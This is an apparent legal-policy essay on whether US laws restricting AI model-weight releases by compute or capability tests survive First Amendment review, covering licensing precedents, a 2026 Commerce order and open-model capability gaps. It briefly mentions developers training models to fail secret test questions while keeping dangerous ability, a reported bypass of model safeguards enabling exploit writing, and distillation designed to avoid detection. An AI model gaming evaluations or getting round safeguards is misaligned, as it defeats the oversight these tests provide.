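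This reply is persuasive for cyberattacks, where the test resembles the harm and a computer can record whether the model succeeded. It is weaker for biology as long as the evidence consists mostly of written questions. Better evidence would come from trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work, some with the model and some with only the internet. A large difference between the groups would show that the model helps untrained people substantially, which is close to what the capability version of the statute means by "material help."

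## Licensing, vagueness and official discretion

Under a capability trigger, an official has to review a model's test results and decide whether the developer may publish the weights. If weights are speech, even partly, that official is licensing speech, and the Supreme Court has limited how officials can do that since the days of film censorship. A compute trigger may not need such an official, because a developer can tell from its own records whether a model crosses the threshold. The choice of trigger therefore affects the procedure the Constitution requires as well as the level of scrutiny.

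### Maryland's film censors

In the early 1960s, Maryland required a license from its State Board of Censors to show any film except a newsreel. The board rejected films it considered obscene, corrupting or likely to incite crime. State law treated films that taught people how to use narcotics as likely to incite crime, so the board was partly restricting instructions, as a weapons-related capability trigger would. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the board. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the film would have received a license.

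In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice William Brennan wrote that a censor's business is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge would. If an appeal takes too long, the censor's decision becomes final in practice. In the one reported Maryland case that showed the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

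Brennan did not forbid film licensing, but he required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the film is not protected expression.
- Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the license or go to court. Any restraint in the meantime can only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

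Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days of administrative process before a case reached a judge was too long. Brennan's model was a New York law on obscene books. It required a judge to hold a hearing within a day after both sides filed their arguments and to rule within two days after the hearing ended.

If *Freedman* applied in full to the capability version of the hypothetical statute, an agency that failed a model would have to sue quickly and prove its case to a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would probably not satisfy *Freedman*, because they could hold back a release for 135 days and leave it to the developer to go to court.

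The government could reply that a theater can stop showing a film but a developer can't recall released weights. That is a good reason for a temporary hold, which *Freedman* already allows, but not for a long one. Brennan declined to set rigid time limits and suggested that exhibitors could submit films well before opening night. A developer could hand over a model several weeks before its planned release. Delay can still harm the developer, because a model can become outdated in a few months. Brennan had a similar worry about exhibitors, who might win in court only after the best time to show a film had passed.

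The government would also have to know what it needed to prove. Maryland could lawfully ban obscene films, but a model's technical explanations may be protected speech. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Releasing a dangerous model would probably cause irreparable damage, but the government would have more trouble showing that the damage was immediate.

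### Chicago's park permits

The Chicago Park District required a permit for any event with more than 50 people. It granted the Windy City Hemp Development Board some permits for marijuana legalization rallies and refused others. The organizers argued that *Freedman* required the Park District to go to court after every refusal.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit system like Chicago's doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that none of the 13 grounds for refusing a permit concerned what a speaker might say, and that picnickers and soccer players needed permits too. Such a system still needs standards clear enough to guide the official and let a court review the decision. Chicago's ordinance met this requirement because it listed the grounds for refusal, required a decision within 28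 days and made officials explain refusals in writing.

Some licensing systems fall between the two cases. *City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts D-4* (2004) concerned a Colorado city's licenses for adult businesses. The city singled out businesses by the kind of material they sold, but it granted licenses on fairly objective grounds unrelated to the content of any particular book or film. The Supreme Court still required a prompt judicial decision, but held that the state's ordinary court procedures were enough.

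If the compute version of the statute is written as a flat ban, it needs no license. A prosecutor would have to prove after publication that the training run exceeded 10^26 operations. Courts mostly use "prior restraint" for licenses and for orders issued in advance, so a ban enforced this way would probably avoid *Freedman*. But no official could approve the release of a harmless model, which makes the ban's tailoring harder to defend.

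Congress could instead require a certificate that a model is below the threshold. An official would check the developer's records and have to issue the certificate if the total was low enough. Lawyers call such a decision ministerial, because it leaves the official no choice once the facts are known. Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them busy 40 percent of the time:

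> 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 operations

The developer could publish this model, but not at 60 percent, which would bring the total to about 1.04 × 10^26. A statute would therefore need to specify whether officials should use the chips' logs or an estimate, and how to count later training. Two officials with the same records should then reach the same answer.

Such a check has much in common with Chicago's permits, but there are two differences. Scalia relied partly on the need to share limited space in public parks, and developers publishing files online do not compete for space. Chicago's ordinance also covered many kinds of activity, while a release law would cover only the publication of weights. Later in 2002, in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton*, a case brought by Jehovah's Witnesses, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's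 permit requirement for people who went door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and the mayor's office issued it routinely. An AI developer could cite that decision to argue that even an automatic permit burdens speech, although the government has a much better reason to check the largest AI models than a village has to register people who go door to door.

### Permission from the mayor

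Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before putting newsracks on city property. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing, but the ordinance did not specify which reasons were acceptable. The mayor could also attach any terms that seemed "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the city, even though the newspaper had not applied for a permit.

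Brennan gave two reasons for letting the newspaper sue first. A publisher that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its criticism to keep that approval. If the mayor refuses, a court with no standard to apply can't easily tell a real safety concern from an excuse. The city asked the justices to presume that the mayor would act only for proper reasons. Brennan answered that the limits have to appear in the law itself, in a binding interpretation of it or in a well-established practice.

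The same problem would arise if a law let the Secretary of Commerce block any model that seemed "unsafe." An administration could use that power against a model whose political answers it disliked and give safety as the reason. A compute trigger would also give developers an incentive to please officials if the Secretary could waive the 10^26 limit "in the public interest." *Thomas* allows some flexibility. Chicago's officials could overlook a harmless defect in an application, but they were working from a list of permissible grounds.

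The ruling may not help a developer if weights are not speech. Brennan distinguished newsracks from soda machines because a mayor who decides where someone can sell soda gains little control over what the vendor says. Rozenshtein considers weights mainly functional, which could make them more like soda machines. But officials who decide which language models the public can download have some influence over what people read, so newsracks seem the closer comparison.

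### "Material help" and "catastrophic risk"

Vague wording gives officials discretion even when a statute appears to set a standard. It also leaves developers unsure what the law forbids. Under the Due Process Clause, a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. Courts demand more clarity when a law affects speech, and they tolerate more vagueness when businesses can ask an agency what a rule means. Freedman also challenged Maryland's film standards as vague, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not need to decide that claim.

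The capability version forbids releasing a model "found able to give material help in making a biological weapon." A model that teaches a student sterile technique or translates a foreign microbiology paper helps in a small way. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the help, what they could have done without it or how much help counts. If an official made the finding before release, these gaps would give the official too much power. If the developer had to judge its own model and face prosecution for a mistake, it might withhold harmless models.

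*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned help for terrorist groups, gives the government some support. The plaintiffs argued that terms such as "training" and "expert advice or assistance" were too vague. The Supreme Court disagreed because the terms clearly covered what these plaintiffs wanted to do, even if other cases might be uncertain. Congress had also added definitions, such as one limiting "training" to teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. By analogy, "material help" would probably survive a challenge by the developer of a model that could guide a novice through an entire weapon project. The term would be much harder to defend against a developer whose model slightly improved an expert's troubleshooting.

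The statutes and bills that use the term "catastrophic risk" put a number on the harm, such as more than 50 deaths, but not on its probability. One official might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm "material," while another might set the line at one in a million.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered any crime presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough. The Court added that terms like "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when a judge applies them to something a person actually did. Officials assessing an unreleased model would have a real model to test, but they would have to imagine the people who might download it. *Thomas* is more helpful to the government because it approved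 a standard of "unreasonable danger" to health or safety. However, park officials know far more about dangerous crowds than anyone knows about AI-assisted attacks.

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by writing the test into the rule:

> No one may release a model if, under the published protocol, novices using it complete at least twice as many of the listed laboratory tasks as novices using only the internet. Within 30 days of receiving the model, the agency must either clear its release or ask a court to stop it.

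This version specifies the user, baseline, test, cut-off and deadline. A developer could run the same trial before submitting its model, and a judge could check whether the agency had followed the protocol. Officials would have little discretion to act on a dislike of the model's politics.

The thirty-day deadline, however, may be too short to recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and let their cultures grow. Officials would then have to use written questions, which are faster but provide weaker evidence. Congress could allow more time by letting developers submit a nearly finished model, but further training might change the test result.

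Publishing every test question would let developers train a model to fail those questions while leaving the dangerous ability intact. Some questions might also reveal how to make a weapon. An agency could publish the method, scoring and cut-off but keep the questions secret, and a judge could inspect them privately if a developer objected. This secrecy would make it harder for the developer to challenge a bad question.

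A rule about weapons instructions would be content-based however precisely it was drafted, so it would probably still need *Freedman*'s safeguards. A rule based on whether a model can break into a practice network is more likely to qualify for the lighter requirements *Thomas* sets for content-neutral rules.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main real example of these problems is the Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order restricted access to models on the company's servers, not published weights. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to the government and a few dozen organizations, while Fable 5 was a public version with more safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order, a letter Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on June 12, required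 Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Commerce allowed some trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

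The letter's stated ground was the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The reported cause was that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

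In practice, this was a capability trigger without a published test. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials impose a license requirement on one company confidentially. Other developers could not learn from it what score or behavior would lead to the same treatment. The more serious problem was that Commerce cut off access people already had, on almost no notice and before any judge had considered the matter. The order's length mattered less, since 18 days is shorter than the 28 that Chicago had to process a park permit. If *Freedman* or *Lakewood* applied to AI models, the government would have had trouble defending that procedure.

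The letter worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Hosting also mattered legally, because treating a user's access to a hosted model as an export was new. Commerce had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Giving a foreign person the weights fits the export rules more easily, as Harvard Law Review notes, but those rules also exempt software already widely disseminated.

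Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking the federal trial court in Washington to cancel the directive and block its enforcement. It said its business had been significantly hurt because its Canadian teams lost access. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, because letting someone use a model does not release the technology behind it. It also relied on a law that protects "informational materials" from certain economic controls. The second argument looks weaker, since that protection limits a different statute from the ones Commerce cited.

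Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, leaving little for a court to block. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have followed. A short-lived order can therefore do damage and end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

Officials can also influence releases without issuing an order. An executive order of June 2 created a voluntary process in which the government can review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is when export controls may follow, and reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved organizations. Conner notes that by October it was unclear even who had access to the administration's unpublished framework.

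Such a system could violate the First Amendment even if the government called it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship even though the commission could not ban anything itself. A developer making the same argument would have to show that officials had threatened it rather than just asked for its cooperation.

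### Safeguards even if weights are not speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That might be prudent because, under *Freedman*, people can challenge a defective licensing law even if a better law could have prohibited what they did. A developer that published a dangerous model without a license might therefore escape punishment because Congress had failed to include a deadline or provide for judicial review.

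Alex Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider review of constitutional and administrative law. It advises policymakers to assume that AI models have a high level of First Amendment protection. It recommends that a licensing law include clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a government duty to justify refusals. The paper also discusses procedural due process, under which officials would generally need to give a developer notice and a chance to respond before taking away a legal interest in its model. Congress would need to define when the developer acquires that interest, for example when training ends or when an agency grants a license.

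Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who defended capability rules in Lawfare as limits on what weights do, would probably consider many of these added safeguards unnecessary. If they are right, Congress could regulate releases through ordinary administrative procedures. The safeguards would then require some government time and money without narrowing the range of models the government could lawfully restrict.

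The more serious drawback is that officials may rush and make a bad decision. *Freedman* requires the government to approve the speech or go to court by a fixed date, but under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act, a developer has to wait if officials do nothing. A law that automatically allowed publication after the deadline would protect developers from endless delay, but one late filing could make a dangerous model permanently public. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge grant one short extension when the agency has preliminary evidence of danger and can explain why it needs more time.

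## Using compute to select models and tests to restrict them

A two-stage trigger would spare most developers these procedures. Compute decides which models officials test, and only a failed test stops a release. Congress could combine the two versions of the hypothetical statute like this:

> A developer must submit any model trained with more than 10^25 operations for testing before release. No one may release a submitted model that is found able to materially help someone make a biological weapon.

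A student who trains a small model would not need permission to publish its weights. A company that trains an enormous but harmless model would have to wait for the test and could then publish. Evaluators, who may need weeks and scarce experts for each model, would have a manageable number to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends much the same arrangement.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has a working version of the first stage. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks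 it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data, benchmark results and number of users.

A developer that publishes the weights must still meet those duties. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but it needs more than a compute total to justify that. A developer whose harmless model crosses the 10^25 threshold therefore has extra work to do but can still release it.

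The Trump administration's voluntary review selects models by capability instead. Xinhua (2026) reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that the White House wants developers to submit closed American models whose benchmark scores show the "most advanced" cyber capabilities. Companies and officials may disagree about which models those are, which a compute threshold would avoid. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review also exempts open models. MacCarthy (2026) objects to that exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The exemption leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse.

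### Whether a neutral first stage cures the second

A government lawyer could describe the combined statute as a rule about size, in which the threshold of 10^25 operations brings a model under the law and the test only exempts harmless models.

Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one model passes the biology test while the other fails. Both used the same amount of compute, so only the test result explains why one developer can publish and the other can't. A judge would probably classify the restriction by the test, because the test is the stage that stops publication.

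That is a prediction, since no court appears to have considered a staged rule for software, but earlier rulings support it. Arkansas started with a general sales tax and then exempted magazines on certain subjects. Gilbert started by requiring a permit for outdoor signs and then exempted 23 categories of signs. In both cases the U.S. Supreme Court found the law content-based because of the second step. In the TikTok case, the justices ignored an arguably content-based exclusion because it had no bearing on why the law covered TikTok. If they again focused on the provision that burdens the challenger, they would examine the biology test here.

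The second stage therefore keeps the classification it would have had by itself. A test of whether a model can break into a network without human help would probably still be content-neutral, and a test of whether it can explain a weapon recipe would probably still be content-based.

The level of scrutiny could also depend on who sues. A developer whose model passed the tests after a three-month wait would be challenging the duty to submit it for testing. That duty depends on compute alone, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply, and the developer's best argument would be about the delay.

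Congress might try to avoid the problem by turning the European presumption into a ban on releasing any model above 10^25 operations unless the developer first proved it harmless. The restriction would then appear to depend on compute. The Arkansas and Gilbert rulings suggest that this drafting wouldn't help, because officials would still grant exemptions based on what the model can convey.

Blocking publication until the developer disproves a presumption would also create a new problem. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California offered veterans a property tax exemption but required them to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government, and to prove it if an official doubted them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the procedure, partly because people who have to prove that their speech is lawful will avoid saying anything close to unlawful. *Freedman* applied the same reasoning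 to film censorship. A presumption that only leads to a test is much easier to defend than one that blocks publication.

The first stage still helps the government in other ways. Far fewer people need an official's decision before they can publish, and the official can't single out a small developer whose model gives unwelcome political answers. Copying the Commission's power to designate smaller models would weaken that protection.

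Under strict scrutiny, however, the compute filter could weaken the government's case, because leaving out small biology models would make Congress look less serious about biological weapons. The government could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a limit on fundraising by judicial candidates and said that even under strict scrutiny a state need not address every part of a problem at once. The government would still need a good reason for starting with large models.

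Mark and Scher are fairly confident that requiring government approval for releases would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects models. They classify the requirement as an administrative prior restraint rather than a classic one, and they think its procedures would protect developers enough. But good procedures would not settle whether the test is content-based. Thorlin (2026) is more cautious, concluding in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

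### An invented year of releases

Invented figures can illustrate the practical case for two stages. Suppose developers propose to release 200 models in a year and 8 of them are dangerous. Ten models exceed 10^26 operations, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Forty exceed 10^25, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones.

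With two stages at 10^25, officials would test 40 models, of which 6 are dangerous and 34 harmless. They would stop 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 dangerous models and 0.05 × 34 = 1.7 harmless ones. (The fractions are averages over many such years.)

| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models stopped, of 8 | Harmless models stopped, of 192 | Share of stopped models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone at 10^26 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
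| Compute alone at 10^25 | 0 | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| Tests on all models | 200 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 40% |
| Two stages at 10^26 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 91% |
| Two stages at 10^25 | 40 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 74% |

Testing every model stops the most dangerous models, but most of the models it blocks are harmless, because harmless models are much more common. It also makes the developers of all 200 models wait for permission.

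Adding a test at a given compute threshold can't stop more dangerous models than the threshold alone, because the test can only exempt models from the ban. At 10^26, it exempts 5.7 harmless models and 0.8 dangerous ones. A challenger could use this comparison in a *McCullen* argument against a pure compute ban. The government could answer that a single missed model might lead to thousands of deaths and that nobody can recall a model after its release. This answer has some merit, but it would also support banning every model that officials aren't sure is safe.

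The table also shows that as the law covers models trained with less compute, a larger share of the models it stops are harmless. Lowering the two-stage threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 stops 1.6 more dangerous models and 1.4 more harmless ones, and requires 30 extra tests. Extending the tests to every model stops another 1.6 dangerous models, but it also stops 7.9 more harmless ones and requires 160 extra tests. The share rises because, in this example, one model in 15 between the two thresholds is dangerous, compared with one in 80 below 10^25.

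A threshold of 10^25 looks like the best compromise here, but only because most of the dangerous models are large. If better algorithms allowed two of them to be trained with less than 10^25, the two-stage rule would stop 3.2 dangerous models instead of 4.8, while testing all models would still stop 6.4.

### Foreign weights that are already public

All of these figures depend on the assumption that stopping a release keeps the capability out of circulation. An American law can't keep it out if a foreign developer has already published a comparable model, and several of the best open models are Chinese.

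Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on December 3. For each open model, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general capability index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368.

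Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, but Kimi's had been public since November 4. If the government had blocked Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, which had a higher score. A general score does not show whether Ergo is better at something specific, such as virology, so the government might still have had a case, but it would have had to prove that difference. The same objection would not apply to blocking the weights of the model that scored 368, because no open model had a score close to that.

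The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts GLM-5.3's score in October at 160, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The leading closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

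This thinking was already part of American policy in 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study requested by President Biden's executive order. NTIA examined the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to keep measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, and to be ready to act. It also warned that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

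Marginal risk began as a policy idea, but it fits the legal tests well. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would struggle to show that a ban on publishing what anyone can download from a Chinese company does much good. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, officials would disregard a rival's model when deciding whether information is already available. Congress can enact that rule, but a court could still consider what the ban had achieved.

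Extending the ban to foreign models would not solve the problem. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that putting a foreign company on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties does not stop Americans from downloading its public files, and that emergency economic powers exempt informational materials. A new statute could go further, but Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. An attacker in another country could also ignore the ban.

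### What a few months can buy

Supporters of restrictions can accept all this and reply that a delay of several months is worth having. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

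The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, then the best open model in its tests, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so the preparation time appears to be shrinking. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

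If an American company published the weights of one of those closed models, the preparation time would end that day. A restriction on the leading American models therefore protects that time, though only temporarily.

How much the delay protects people depends on what defenders do with the time. Four to seven months may be enough to protect a browser but not every hospital. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore already face a capable public model and have to deliver fixes faster whatever Congress does. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, expects the number of newly found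 flaws to take a long time to level off.

Defenders also use open models. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models broke into them. It also quotes Papadatos, a critic who thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can be true, since a company with a skilled security team can put a new model to use much faster than a hospital.

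A government arguing that delay is valuable would have a stronger case if it gave defenders access to the closed model during the delay, and if the restriction ended once comparable weights became public elsewhere. Officials would need another evaluation to decide which weights were comparable, but the developer would have a strong incentive to supply the evidence. The argument is harder to make for biology, because the institute says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities, and a vaccine may take longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.

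### Less restrictive alternatives

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If Congress enacts one, a challenger will list less restrictive measures, and the government will have to explain why they would not work.

**Staged release.** Nobel and colleagues criticize treating AI as either open or closed. Z.AI chose to release GLM-5.3 gradually, giving only vetted researchers access for the first 60 days. A law could require the same for every model above a compute threshold. If the period is fixed, no official decides when it ends, which avoids much of the licensing problem. The main safety weakness is that any one of the researchers could leak the file. The law would also still delay lawful speech, and a court would want to know the purpose of the 60-day delay.

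A notice period restricts developers less. The developer tells the government that it will publish in, say, 30 days, and the government can use the time to test the model, warn software companies or ask a judge for an order. In the invented example, notice at 10^25 would delay 34 harmless models by a month without blocking any of them. The rule would be content-neutral because it depends only on compute. But after the month, the developer can publish even a dangerous model unless the government has persuaded it not to or obtained a court order. The government would need some other law as the basis for that order.

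Congress could also require testing and leave the decision about release to the developer. This would avoid a ban but raise the same speech problem as California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI challenged. According to an explainer in Lawfare, courts usually treat a requirement to say something specific as content-based, though they are more lenient with commercial speech. Congress could reduce the burden by having developers send results to an agency privately. A careful company would hesitate to publish a model after recording that the model had failed a weapons test, if only because victims could use the record in court. A reckless company, or one with little money to lose, might publish anyway.

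**Safe harbors.** A safe harbor protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes one to encourage releases. AI companies would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In exchange, they would publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan would give users American alternatives to Chinese models, but it would not bind a company that didn't want the antitrust protection.

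Congress could instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they tested their models to a published standard. This would be safer under the First Amendment than protecting only developers who keep their weights private. *Speiser* also held that denying people a tax exemption because of their speech amounts to penalizing the speech, so a safe harbor that depends on not releasing weights might face the same objection as a ban.

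Stout would regulate the companies that provide access to models rather than the weights, since those companies can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. Some of the foreign progress may depend on that access. The White House has said that Moonshot built an earlier Kimi model by training on the outputs of an Anthropic model, using methods designed to avoid detection. If that is right, better account security at American companies could widen the gap without restricting what anyone publishes. The same approach has some value after a release because, as NTIA observed, people often run large models in commercial data centers, and the operators could refuse customers who use the models for attacks. It would not help with a model small enough to run on an attacker's own computer.
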